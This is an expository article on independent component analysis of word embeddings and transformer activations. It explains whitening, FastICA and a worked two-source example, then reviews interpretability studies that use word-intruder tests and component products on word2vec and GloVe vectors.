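# Independent component analysis of word embeddings and transformer activations

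## What ICA does to a set of word vectors or activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for splitting mixed measurements into the separate sources behind them. It came out of signal processing in the 1980s. The standard example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its unknown distances from the speakers. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) explains how to recover the voices from the recordings alone, assuming little more than that the voices vary independently of each other.

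Researchers have since applied the method to the vectors inside language models. Such a model represents each word as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name. ICA replaces the original coordinates with new ones, each a weighted sum of the old, that are often easier to interpret. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to English word vectors with 300 coordinates. The words *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles* scored high on one new axis, and *cars*, *car* and *ferrari* scored high on another. ICA finds these axes from the distribution of the vectors alone, without a dictionary or labels.

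### Embeddings, activations and the data matrix

An embedding is a vector that represents a word, an image or a token (the unit of text a language model processes, often a word or part of one). Older systems such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. Course slides from Vassar (2025) show the drawback with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." In this sentence "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. A static embedding has the same vector for "it" in both versions. A contextual embedding depends on the surrounding text, so the two vectors differ.

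Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, compute contextual vectors layer by layer. At each token position, the model starts with the token's static input embedding. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, a feedforward step processes the position's own vector, and both add their output to that vector. McCormick (2025) stresses in *Patterns and Messages* that this process is additive, so the final vector is the input embedding plus everything the layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is an activation, or hidden state.

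ICA starts from an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ in which each row is a vector and each column is a coordinate. For static embeddings, each row represents a word. Yamagiwa and colleagues used 50,000 words and $d=300$ for each of seven languages. For activations, the rows are vectors saved while running the model on a body of text. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses one million vectors per layer, taken from randomly sampled token positions, so a common word appears in many rows with different vectors. ICA always begins by subtracting each column's mean, which centers the data on the origin.

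*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) raises a doubt about this kind of input, because the textbook uses of ICA involve time series or images, and a table of embeddings has no comparable continuity from one row to the next. The doubt seems minor for basic ICA. Hyvärinen and Oja note, about recordings of brain activity, that the basic method ignores correlations over time. It depends on how the values in each direction are distributed, so shuffling the rows of $X$ changes nothing of substance.

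### Whitening, and the freedom it leaves

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated axes and ranks them by variance. It starts from the covariance matrix of the centered data and factors it:

$$C = \frac{X^\top X}{n} = E D E^\top .$$

The columns of $E$ are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the variance of the data along each of them. Whitening goes one step further and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation:

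$$Z = XA, \qquad A = E D^{-1/2}, \qquad \frac{Z^\top Z}{n} = I .$$

Every column of $Z$ has variance 1, and no two columns are correlated. The data, which varied more in some directions than in others, now has the same variance in every direction.

That condition does not pin down the axes. Take any orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection, for which $R^\top R = RR^\top = I$. Then

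$$\frac{(ZR)^\top (ZR)}{n} = R^\top \frac{Z^\top Z}{n} R = R^\top R = I,$$

so the rotated data are still white. The inner product of any two rows survives as well:

$$(z_i R)(z_j R)^\top = z_i R R^\top z_j^\top = z_i z_j^\top .$$

Rotating the axes therefore doesn't change lengths, distances or cosine similarities (the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1). Whitening does change them, because it stretches the space. But any two whitened versions of the same data give the same similarity between two words, so ICA and whitened PCA get the same score on a benchmark that uses only cosine similarities over all components.

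*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) compares the words *ultraviolet* and *light* using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.485 on both the PCA and ICA axes, because the rotation between the two sets of axes does not change it. The similarity is a sum of 300 products, one per axis. On the ICA axes, a single product contributes 0.296 of the total. It comes from an axis whose top words concern the spectrum, where the two words score 0.535 and 0.554. On the PCA axes, no product is nearly that large, and the total comes from many modest contributions.

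Means, variances and correlations thus cannot distinguish one rotation of whitened data from another. Before whitening, the PCA axes stood out because they had the largest variances, but afterwards every direction has variance 1. ICA therefore has to use the third and higher moments, which are averages of cubes, fourth powers and so on. If the data were exactly Gaussian, these would not help either, because a whitened Gaussian distribution is the same after any rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2023, but reported that it did not affect the embeddings they studied.

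Whitening leaves only a rotation to find, which roughly halves the number of free parameters. With $d = 300$ coordinates, a general linear map has 90,000 free parameters, while a rotation has $d(d-1)/2$, or 44,850. Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem, though it is by far the easier half.

### Why the least Gaussian axes

The model behind ICA supposes that each observed vector is a linear mixture of $d$ hidden scores, and that these scores are statistically independent. Two variables are independent if the value of one gives no information at all about the value of the other. Zero correlation is a weaker condition, since it only rules out a straight-line relation. When the model is true, whitening turns the unknown mixing into a pure rotation, so the hidden scores are

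$$S = ZR$$

for some orthogonal $R$. The task is to find which one.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent random variables is, under mild conditions, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Each row's score on an arbitrary axis through the whitened cloud is a weighted sum of several hidden sources, so the distribution of scores will usually look more Gaussian than those of the sources. This mixing stops only when the axis lines up with one source. ICA therefore turns the axes until the distributions along them are as far from Gaussian as possible.

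Hyvärinen and Oja call this argument heuristic and then supply a firmer one. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, and among all variables with a given variance the Gaussian has the most. The negentropy $J(y)$ of a variable $y$ is the amount by which its entropy falls short of that maximum. For uncorrelated scores of variance 1, the mutual information, which is zero exactly when the scores are independent, obeys

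$$I(y_1,\dots,y_d) = \text{constant} - \sum_j J(y_j).$$

Making the scores as independent as possible and making them as non-Gaussian as possible, in total, are then the same problem.

Skewness and excess kurtosis are simpler measures of non-Gaussianity that help describe an axis after ICA has found it. For a score $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1, the skewness is the average of $y^3$. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the positive side. The excess kurtosis is the average of $y^4$, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large when a few values are extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if it has far more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance. On a heavy-tailed axis, most words have scores near zero and a small group has scores far from zero. If the words in that group have something in common, a person can name the axis.

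### An example with two sources

Suppose two independent properties each apply to one word in ten. Let each property have a source that equals 3 for words with the property and $-1/3$ for words without it. Each source has mean $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times \tfrac13 = 0$ and variance $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times \tfrac19 = 1$, so the two independent sources are already white. The skewness of each is $0.1 \times 27 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{27} \approx 2.67$. The fourth moment is $0.1 \times 81 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{81} \approx 8.11$, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 5.11.

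Rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$y_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Hyvärinen and Oja give two rules for calculating the kurtosis. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by $\alpha$ multiplies its kurtosis by $\alpha^4$. Their unnormalized definition equals excess kurtosis here because the variance is 1. Each source has weight $1/\sqrt2$, whose fourth power is $1/4$, so each new axis has excess kurtosis $\tfrac14(5.11) + \tfrac14(5.11) \approx 2.56$, half the original value. The skewness falls to about 1.89 on the sum axis. It falls to zero on the difference axis because the two long tails now point in opposite directions. Intermediate angles give intermediate values.

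| Rotation | Excess kurtosis, both axes | Skewness, first axis | Skewness, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.11 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 15° | 4.47 | 2.45 | 2.36 |
| 30° | 3.19 | 2.07 | 1.40 |
| 45° | 2.56 | 1.89 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the rotated data could recover the two original properties, without knowing what they were, by rotating the axes until the kurtosis peaked.

The same example shows why a wrongly rotated axis is hard to read. On the sum axis, 81 percent of words score $-0.47$ (neither property), 18 percent score 1.89 (exactly one) and 1 percent score 4.24 (both), so a list of high-scoring words would mix the two properties. Although $y_1$ and $y_2$ are uncorrelated, they are dependent, because whenever $y_2$ is not zero, the word has exactly one of the properties and $y_1$ must equal 1.89.

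### FastICA step by step

Kurtosis is easy to calculate but fragile, because a fourth power lets a few outliers dominate. A single score of 20 contributes 160,000 to the sum of fourth powers. FastICA, the algorithm that most studies of embeddings use, usually works with a gentler function, $G(y) = \log\cosh y$. Near zero it behaves like $y^2/2$, and far out it grows only like $|y|$, so the same score of 20 contributes about 19.3. The average of $G$ over a standard Gaussian is about 0.3746, and the contrast, the quantity that stands in for negentropy, is the squared gap

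$$\Big(\text{average of } \log\cosh y \;-\; 0.3746\Big)^2 .$$

In the example above, the average of $\log\cosh$ is 0.280 on either source axis. After the 45-degree rotation, it is 0.341 on the sum axis and 0.301 on the difference axis, both closer to the Gaussian value.

To find one component, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Center and whiten the data to get $Z$.
2. Draw a random vector $w$ of length 1.
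3. Compute the score $y_i = z_i \cdot w$ of every row.
4. Replace $w$ with
$$w^{+} = \frac1n\sum_i z_i \tanh(y_i) \;-\; \Big(\frac1n\sum_i \big(1-\tanh^2 y_i\big)\Big)\, w .$$
5. Divide $w^{+}$ by its length and use it as the new $w$.
6. Go back to step 3 until $w$ stops turning, that is, until its inner product with the previous $w$ is almost 1 or $-1$.

The function $\tanh$ in step 4 is the derivative of $\log\cosh$. The formula is an approximate form of Newton's method, so there is no step size to choose. Its two terms would cancel exactly for Gaussian data, so any direction that remains after the subtraction comes from non-Gaussian structure.

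The rule takes very few updates on the two-source example. Suppose $w$ starts at $(0.8, 0.6)$ in the coordinates of the sources, 36.9 degrees from the first source. One update gives $(-0.157, -0.041)$, or $(-0.967, -0.254)$ after rescaling. The vector now points the opposite way, which is harmless, and the line through it is 14.7 degrees from the first source. The next two updates reduce the angle to 3.5 and then 0.4 degrees.

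Liu and Han state the ICA objective as finding the rotation that maximizes the average of the contrast function $G$. If $G$ is $\log\cosh$, that formula taken literally would favor the 45-degree rotation here, because heavy tails push the average of $\log\cosh$ below its Gaussian value, so maximizing it would favor lighter tails. The objective should instead maximize the squared difference between the average and its Gaussian value. The update rule in step 4 does not have this problem, as the shrinking angles show.

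To find many components, the algorithm must stop several vectors from converging on the same axis. One way is to find them one at a time and subtract from each new vector its projections onto the earlier ones. The parallel version updates all of them together and, after every round, makes the matrix $W$ that holds them as rows orthogonal again:

$$W \leftarrow (WW^\top)^{-1/2}\, W .$$

The parallel version with $\log\cosh$ is the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.FastICA*. Yamagiwa and colleagues used this implementation in 2023, but raised the limit from the default 200 rounds to 10,000 and tightened the tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-10}$. FastICA works with little difficulty on word vectors of a few hundred dimensions, but Liu and Han report that a plain run often fails to converge on the activations of larger models.

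### What comes out, and what is arbitrary in it

A component is one of the resulting axes together with the score that each word or token has on it. Its scale, sign and order are set by convention. Doubling a source and halving its mixing weights would leave the data unchanged, so the usual choice is to give every component variance 1. Flipping the signs of both would also leave the data unchanged. The components have no natural order, unlike principal components, which are ranked by variance. Yamagiwa and colleagues flip each axis so that its skewness is positive and then sort the axes from most to least skewed. The number in "Axis 26" in one of their papers therefore gives only the axis's position in that ranking.

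The random start in step 2 is another source of arbitrariness. If the model holds and the data are plentiful, different starts should give the same components, apart from their order and signs. On real data, two runs may also find somewhat different axes. Scikit-learn's documentation advises fixing the random seed to make a run repeatable, but that doesn't show that another seed would give the same components.

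A rotation of a $d$-dimensional space has $d$ axes, so ICA yields at most 300 components from 300-dimensional embeddings, however many distinct topics the vocabulary covers. Yamagiwa and colleagues list this among the limitations of linear methods of this kind. Dropping the principal components with the smallest variances during whitening lowers the number of components and can also reduce noise. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* notes that fitting a given number of components also requires at least that many embeddings.

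Combining the two steps gives $S = XB$ with $B = AR$. The $j$-th column of $B$ is the reading direction of component $j$, and the inner product of a centered vector with it is the component's score. Conversely, $X = SB^{-1}$, and the $j$-th row of $B^{-1}$ is the writing direction, the vector added to an embedding or activation when the score rises by 1. The two directions coincide in the whitened space but generally differ in the original space, because whitening shrinks some directions and stretches others. Liu and Han use reading directions to find the tokens on which a component is strong, and writing directions to alter a model's activations. When ICA extracts fewer than $d$ components, $B$ is not square and a pseudo-inverse replaces $B^{-1}$.

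If the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, then ICA recovers those sources up to sign, order and scale, given enough data. If the data don't fit this model, ICA still returns axes along which they are strongly non-Gaussian, but the scores on those axes may not be independent, so their dependence needs to be measured.

### Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative

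Researchers most often compare ICA on language models with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. For an activation $x$, an encoder computes $m$ numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_m(x)$, most of them zero, and a decoder forms the reconstruction $\hat x = b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, v_k$, where $b$ is a constant vector and the $v_k$ are the learned directions. An SAE feature is one entry of this dictionary, with an activation value $f_k(x)$ and a decoder direction $v_k$. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ and enforces sparsity, either through a penalty proportional to $\sum_k |f_k(x)|$ or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest values and setting the rest to zero. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions; the tutorial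 *Mechanistic Interpretability & Sparse Autoencoders* gives 16,384 or 65,536 features as typical sizes for activations of dimension 4,096. ICA could return at most 4,096 components for such activations. With all 4,096 it would rebuild every activation exactly, but nearly every component would have a nonzero score on every token, whereas an SAE accepts some reconstruction error to keep the number of active features small.

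## Early studies and the word intruder test

### Components of word counts

Researchers applied ICA to words years before word2vec appeared in 2013. Their input was a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, such as "followed by *the*". Each cell held the number of times the word occurred in that context. Words with the same grammatical role have similar rows because they occur in similar contexts. *Must* and *can*, for instance, tend to come before the same verbs.

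The usual way to condense such a table was singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorization that gives the same axes as PCA when the data are centered. The condensed vectors were useful for searching documents, but people could rarely say what a single coordinate meant. In 2005, Väyrynen and Honkela compared SVD with ICA on this point in *Comparison of independent component analysis and singular value decomposition in word context analysis*, a paper for the AKRR'05 conference. They devised a score for how well individual axes match linguistic categories, and concluded that ICA came closer to human intuition.

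In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) ran a trial small enough to check by hand, then used the same score in a longer study. For the trial, they took 4.9 million words of email from the Connectionists mailing list, chose 100 common words, and counted how often each of the 2,000 most frequent words came immediately after each of the 100. They replaced every count $c$ with $\log(c+1)$, which reduces the influence of very frequent words and leaves zeros at zero. Then they whitened the data and ran FastICA to extract ten components.

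Several components matched familiar word classes. The strongest words on component ten were *will*, *can*, *may*, *should*, *would* and *must*, and component eight was mostly adjectives such as *neural*, *computational* and *cognitive*. Some words scored high on more than one component. *Model* and *network* scored high on component three, which was common to nouns, while *models* and *networks* scored high on both component three and component five. *Psychology* and *neuroscience* combined component three with component four, whose top words concern sciences and universities. Other components mixed word classes. The strongest words on component two were *is*, *are*, *have* and *has*, followed by *I*, *we* and *they*. Honkela and colleagues attributed such mixtures to using only ten components for a hundred words.

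For the main experiment, they used about 22 million words from Project Gutenberg e-books. The table had 10,000 words and 2,000 contexts, because they counted each of 1,000 frequent words separately when it came just before a word and when it came just after. They compared the results with 58 word categories from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a hand-checked grammatical tag.

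The score works on two categories and two axes at a time. Take adjectives and verbs as the categories, and let $x_n$ and $y_n$ be the scores of word $n$ on the two axes, each scaled to variance 1. The word then contributes

$$
r_n = \begin{cases}
|x_n| - |y_n| & \text{if it is only an adjective,}\\
|y_n| - |x_n| & \text{if it is only a verb,}\\
\sqrt{x_n^2+y_n^2} & \text{if it can be both,}\\
-\sqrt{x_n^2+y_n^2} & \text{if it is neither.}
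\end{cases}
$$

For adjectives and verbs, for example, a good pair of axes puts adjectives far out on one axis, verbs far out on the other, and all other words near the origin. Honkela and colleagues averaged $r_n$ over the vocabulary, kept the best pair of axes for each pair of categories, and then averaged over all pairs of categories. ICA scored clearly higher than SVD at every number of components they plotted, and both methods improved with more components.

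The comparison is fair in that both methods started from the same reduced and whitened data, so the ICA axes were only a rotation of the SVD axes and carried the same total information. But the score favors heavy-tailed axes whether or not they match any category. It subtracts the distance from the origin of each word that belongs to neither category, and most words belong to neither, which is why all the plotted values are negative. On two independent Gaussian axes of variance 1, a word's average distance from the origin is 1.25. On two axes like the sources in the earlier example, where one word in ten scores 3 and the rest score $-1/3$, it is 0.97. Some of ICA's lead could come from this difference.

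The scatterplots for adjectives and verbs provide more direct evidence. With 60 components, the best pair of ICA axes lined up with the two categories much more clearly than the best pair of SVD axes did.

These components are mostly grammatical because the contexts were short. Honkela and colleagues point out that counts over whole documents, which ignore word order, hide nearly all grammatical information and bring out topics instead. Väyrynen's doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of representations in natural data* (2017), likewise reports that how the data is set up very strongly affects the representation ICA learns.

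### One-sided components in word2vec

Word2vec trains a small network to predict words from their neighbors and keeps the network's weights as embeddings, rather than storing counts. In *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a corpus made up mostly of news articles, and ran scikit-learn's FastICA on them to get 512 components.

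They describe each end of a component with two lists. The extreme-words have the most extreme scores at that end. The strong-words are the words whose largest absolute score across all 512 components is at that end. The lists can give different impressions. For component 143, the extreme-words begin with *motorcyclist*, *cyclist*, *hiker* and *firefighter*, which might suggest outdoor activities or accidents. The strong-words begin with *man*, *woman*, *journalist* and *person*, so the component seems to be about people in general.

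An annotator read both lists for both ends of every component and tried to name what the words had in common. The annotator could name a meaning for only one end of 378 components, for both ends of 15, and for neither end of the other 119. Of the 378, 35 concerned sports, 28 numbers, 26 countries and 13 individual US states, which is roughly what one would expect from news.

The distribution of scores follows the same pattern. On a typical nameable component, the few words with scores far from zero lie on one side of zero. To measure this, Musil and Mareček calculated the share of each component's strong-words that lay on the more populated side. This share ranges from 50 percent, an even split, to 100 percent, with every strong-word on the same side. The annotator had left most components below 70 percent unnamed. On the one-sided components that did get a name, the named side was always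 the one with more strong-words. The published version, *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2024), reports about 361 one-sided components and 161 spread-out ones. These add up to ten more than the 512 components, so they are best taken as approximate.

This one-sidedness seems to come from the embeddings rather than from FastICA's default contrast. The function $\log\cosh y$ has the same value for $y$ and $-y$, so it does not favor axes with one long tail over axes with two. In the embeddings, words tend to either have a property or lack it, and the words that lack it do not share an opposite property. For example, an axis for tennis has tennis players at one end and no particular group of words at the other.

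Musil and Mareček also ran ICA twice on the same vectors, with different random starts, and correlated every component of one run with every component of the other. Most components had a single close counterpart in the other run, ignoring sign, which is arbitrary in ICA. Components that could be named generally had a counterpart, and those that could not generally did not.

They attribute this to noise. ICA returns as many components as the user requests, so if the embeddings contain fewer than 512 real sources, the extra components must come from the remainder. If the remainder is close to Gaussian, all rotations of it are about equally good, so the resulting axes depend on the random start. The explanation fits the results well, but two runs and one annotator are limited evidence for it. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka examine reproducibility more closely in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency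 in Embeddings with ICA*.

### How the intruder test works

Annotators who study a list of 50 words for long enough will often find a theme, even when there is none. The word intruder test guards against this by asking them a question with a right answer. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which represent each topic in a collection of documents as a list of words with probabilities. Mayhew's 2013 slides on the paper describe the procedure. The experimenter picks a topic, takes its five most probable words, adds a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and shuffles the six. If the topic is coherent, people should be able to spot the added word. The test has since become standard for word embeddings too, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto evaluation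 of interpretability.

Musil and Mareček used four top words and one intruder, which they drew at random from the top 10 percent of words on another randomly chosen component. Each of the 512 components has two ends, so there were 1,024 questions. A judge who guesses will get one in five right, or 204.8 on average. The 2024 version used OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as well as human judges, to see whether a cheap automatic judge could replace people. (In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues had used a version based on distances between word vectors, which needs no judge.) The judges found the following numbers of intruders:

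| Judge | word2vec axes | PCA axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, average | 317.3 (31%) | – | 425.6 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 291.5 (28%) | 273.7 (27%) | 467.1 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | – | 524 (51%) |

All three kinds of judge did better on the ICA axes than on the original word2vec coordinates. Rescaling an axis does not change which words rank highest on it, so the PCA and ICA axes differ in this test only by the rotation that ICA adds after whitening. That rotation raised GPT-3.5's score from 273.7 to 467.1.

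The score of 42 percent is better than it looks, because the practical ceiling is about half of the 1,024 ends. The test covers both ends of every component, but most components have a meaning at one end at most. The top words at the other end are close to a random selection, so a judge can find the intruder only by luck. The annotator found 378 components with one nameable end and 15 with two, which makes 408 nameable ends. A judge who got all of those right and guessed on the other 616 would score about 531, or 52 percent.

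Guessing also hides part of the difference between the methods. Suppose that a person either sees the pattern or guesses. If the person sees it at $k$ ends, the expected score is

$$k + \frac{1024-k}{5}.$$

Setting this equal to the human averages gives $k \approx 276$ for ICA and $k \approx 141$ for word2vec. Under this rough model, people saw a pattern about twice as often on the ICA axes, although the raw scores differ by only a third.

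The correction does not apply to the language models, because Musil and Mareček scored them by a stricter rule. A word's position in a list can affect a model's choice, so they presented each question in five rotated orders and counted the intruder as found if the model chose it in at least three. A model that guessed afresh each time would be credited with finding only about 59 of the 1,024 intruders, while one that chose the same arbitrary word in every order would be credited with about 205. The rule may partly explain why GPT-4 scored below people on word2vec, where more answers have to be guessed. It also makes GPT-4's 524 on ICA more impressive. One possible explanation for that score is that GPT-4 knows more of the names in the news corpus than the human judges did.

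The human judges also agreed with each other far more than they would have by guessing. In the 2022 version, all three annotators found the intruder at 211 of the 1,024 ICA ends, where independent guessing would produce about 8 such cases. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) offers some support for replacing human judges with a language model. It gave both the test on 56 SAE features, using short passages of text instead of single words. The two agreed well on which features were interpretable, though the language model rated them somewhat too low.

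### What a found intruder means

One question per end is enough to compare 1,024 ends with another 1,024, but it gives little evidence about any particular axis, because a guess has a one in five chance of being right even when the list is meaningless. Later studies that use the test ask more questions. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies the internal features of a model that predicts protein structures, runs 24 to 54 trials per feature, also with four genuine examples and one intruder. It counts a feature as interpretable only if accuracy is at least 50 percent.

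The test requires only that the judge see some resemblance among the top words, which need not be one of meaning, so more trials would not settle what the words have in common. Musil and Mareček found resemblances in spelling when they applied ICA to BERT, an early transformer that breaks rare words into pieces. They first averaged BERT's contextual vectors over all occurrences of each piece to get static embeddings. Some of the resulting components grouped pieces that start or end with a particular letter. When they averaged the pieces into whole words, most components grouped words that share a piece, often a short one with no meaning of its own. A judge could find an intruder among such words by looking at the spelling.

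The test can also miss a real pattern if the judge doesn't know enough to see it. One component that the annotator could not name turned out to group words from a particular author's blog posts. Musil and Mareček recognized this only after searching for the words in the training corpus, which the annotator did not have.

The judge also sees only the top four words at each end. The test therefore does not measure whether the thousandth word still has the property to a weaker degree, or whether a system that uses the embeddings uses the axis.

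### Multiplying components

If components represent properties, it should be possible to combine them. Musil and Mareček tried this on word2vec vectors trained on 78 million words of fiction. They first flipped the sign of any component whose strong-words had a negative average score. Then they multiplied each word's scores on two components and listed the words with the highest products.

The top words on a sound component were *rumble*, *booming*, *roar* and *wail*, and those on another component were *cats*, *predators*, *rats* and *predator*. The product of the two was highest for *growl*, *barking*, *purr*, *growls* and *whine*. Multiplying the sound component by one for horses gave *hooves*, *hoofbeats* and *whinny*, and multiplying it by one for churches gave *bells*, *chanting* and *hymns*. Multiplying a clothing component by an army component gave *fatigues*, *uniforms* and *insignia*.

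Multiplication works roughly like the word "and". A word that scores 10 on sound and 0 on animals has a product of 0, while one that scores 4 on both has a product of 16. Addition would rank the first word higher, 10 to 8. Two negative scores also have a positive product, but after the sign flip negative scores are mostly close to zero, so such words seldom reach the top of the list.

On the news corpus, Musil and Mareček multiplied components for countries by components for sports. *Ibrahimovic* ranked first for Sweden times football (soccer), and the results for France times tennis included *Monfils* and *Benneteau*. The method fails where the corpus contains little relevant text. For example, China times football gave *Shui-bian*, from the name of a Taiwanese president, and *Welbeck*, an English player.

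*Nakajima* appeared in the lists for Japan combined with football, Formula 1 and basketball. Musil and Mareček say that the name refers to three different people and that this illustrates that the features are truly independent, since being a name in one sport does not stop a word from being a name in another. But the other words listed for Japan and basketball, *Nikkei*, *Yasukuni* and *Sumitomo*, have nothing to do with basketball, so a very high score on Japan may have been enough to put *Nakajima* on the list. Moreover, one word with several high scores is compatible with independence but cannot establish it, because independence is a property of the whole distribution.

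### Axes that follow the corpus

Some linguists, notably Anna Wierzbicka, hold that the meanings of all words are built from a small stock of basic ones, known as semantic primitives. The lists from the news corpus are evidence that the components are not such primitives, even though they combine by multiplication. The extreme-words of one component are *David* and the surnames of people in the news called David: *Copperfield*, *Archuleta*, *Beckham*, *Nalbandian*, *Plouffe* and *Letterman*. Another component collects the labels that American newspapers attach to members of Congress, such as *R-Mich* and *D-Pa*, and a third collects pop groups. ICA gives an axis to whatever makes a small group of words behave alike in the training text, whether that is a basic concept or a shared first name.

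Even for a distinction as general as gender, whether ICA finds a component depends on the corpus. In the news embeddings, the component for people puts *businesswoman* and *serviceman* at the same end, and no other component orders such words by gender. In embeddings that Musil and Mareček trained on English Wikipedia, one component has *feminist*, *headmistress* and *abbess* at one end and *Jesse*, *Harold* and *Robert* at the other.

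## Heavy tails and sparse meanings in English word embeddings

Musil and Mareček judged components by reading word lists and looking for intruders. In their 2023 experiments on English, Yamagiwa and colleagues instead used the vectors themselves to measure how far the scores on an ICA axis depart from a Gaussian distribution, how close together the top words of an axis lie, and how many axes it takes to represent a word.

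### Word vectors weighted by frequency

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8, an English corpus of 17 million tokens, using skip-gram with negative sampling. This version of word2vec adjusts the vectors so that a word's real neighbors in the text can be distinguished from randomly drawn words. They made 100 passes over the corpus, with a window of ten words and five random words for each real neighbor. They kept only the 47,134 words that occur at least ten times, out of 254,000 different words in text8.

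If each word had one row in the data matrix, a word with ten occurrences would count as much as *the*. To weight words by frequency, they drew 100,000 words with replacement, with probability proportional to frequency. This sample contained 14,942 different words. They then added one row for each of the 15,058 most frequent words missing from the sample, which brought the total to 30,000 words and 115,058 rows. A word that makes up 1 percent of the text thus fills about 1,000 rows and has that much weight in the means, the covariances and the averages in FastICA's update rule. If two of the resulting axes are uncorrelated, they are therefore uncorrelated over words weighted roughly by their frequency in running text, not over a vocabulary in which every word counts equally.

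They also tried an unweighted matrix and two weaker weightings, by the square root and the 3/4 power of frequency. They compared all four options, including plain frequency, by how well the ICA vectors did on analogy and similarity tests with only a few components. The 3/4 power and plain frequency did best, and they chose plain frequency for simplicity. They later used the same tests to compare ICA with other methods, so this choice may have favored ICA slightly.

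They flipped signs and sorted the axes by skewness as usual, then scaled every word vector to length 1 before interpreting the axes. Without this scaling, words with long vectors could top the list on many axes. The square of a scaled score is the share of the word's squared length that lies along that axis, so a score of 0.6 means 36 percent.

### Ferrari as cars plus Italian

Yamagiwa and colleagues label each axis with its top word, written in brackets. *Ferrari* scores high on [cars] (axis 26) and [italian] (axis 34). *Kurosawa* combines [film] and [japanese], *fellini* combines [film] and [italian], and *sushi* combines [dishes] and [japanese]. No word scores high on both [dishes] and [cars].

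Yamagiwa and colleagues write such words as sums, for example ferrari = [cars] + [italian]. With any set of axes, a vector is exactly the sum of 300 terms, one per axis. The substantive claim is that with ICA axes, a few terms are enough to approximate the word's meaning. These examples cannot show that this holds for the whole vocabulary, because the researchers picked them to illustrate combinations. For each pairing of a topic ([dishes], [cars] or [film]) with a nationality ([italian] or [japanese]), they took the 20 words with the highest sum of the two scores and kept the five whose second-highest score among the five axes was largest.

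Some terms in such a sum represent properties other than topic. Liu and Han later split the static token embeddings of the language model Qwen 3.5 2B into components and found that words such as *king* and *queen* combine components for meaning and gender with others for word form and spelling.

### One cloud seen from two angles

Plots of the words on pairs of ICA axes show long, thin spikes along the axes, while plots on pairs of PCA axes look much rounder. Both show the same cloud of points, because the ICA scores are a rotation of the whitened PCA scores. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) has a similar pair of plots, using the 10th and 20th axes of each method. The ICA plot has one spike of words related to biology and another of words related to stars, while the PCA plot has neither.

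The spikes vanish from the PCA plots because a PCA axis usually runs at an angle to many of them. The rules for kurtosis from the two-source example give an idea of how strong this effect can be. Suppose that an axis mixes 300 independent components equally. Each has weight $1/\sqrt{300}$, whose fourth power is 1/90,000, so the axis has

$$300 \times \frac{1}{90{,}000} = \frac{1}{300}$$

of the components' average excess kurtosis. If that average were 30, the mixed axis would have an excess kurtosis of 0.1 and look almost Gaussian.

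Rare properties are one source of heavy tails. If a yes-or-no property applies to a share $p$ of the rows, its excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

Excess kurtosis is $-2$ for a property that half the rows have, 5.1 for one that a tenth have and 95 for one that a hundredth have. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) proves more generally that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has positive excess kurtosis. An axis for food or cars, on which most words score near zero, should therefore have a heavy tail. The converse is not true, since a handful of outliers can also produce a large kurtosis.

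Yamagiwa and colleagues used four measures of non-Gaussianity. The table gives their values for the earlier two-source example, in which each property belongs to one word in ten. Here $y$ is a score with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Measure | Formula | On a source axis | On the two axes after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | average of $y^3$ | 2.67 | 1.89 and 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | average of $y^4$, minus 3 | 5.11 | 2.56 and 2.56 |
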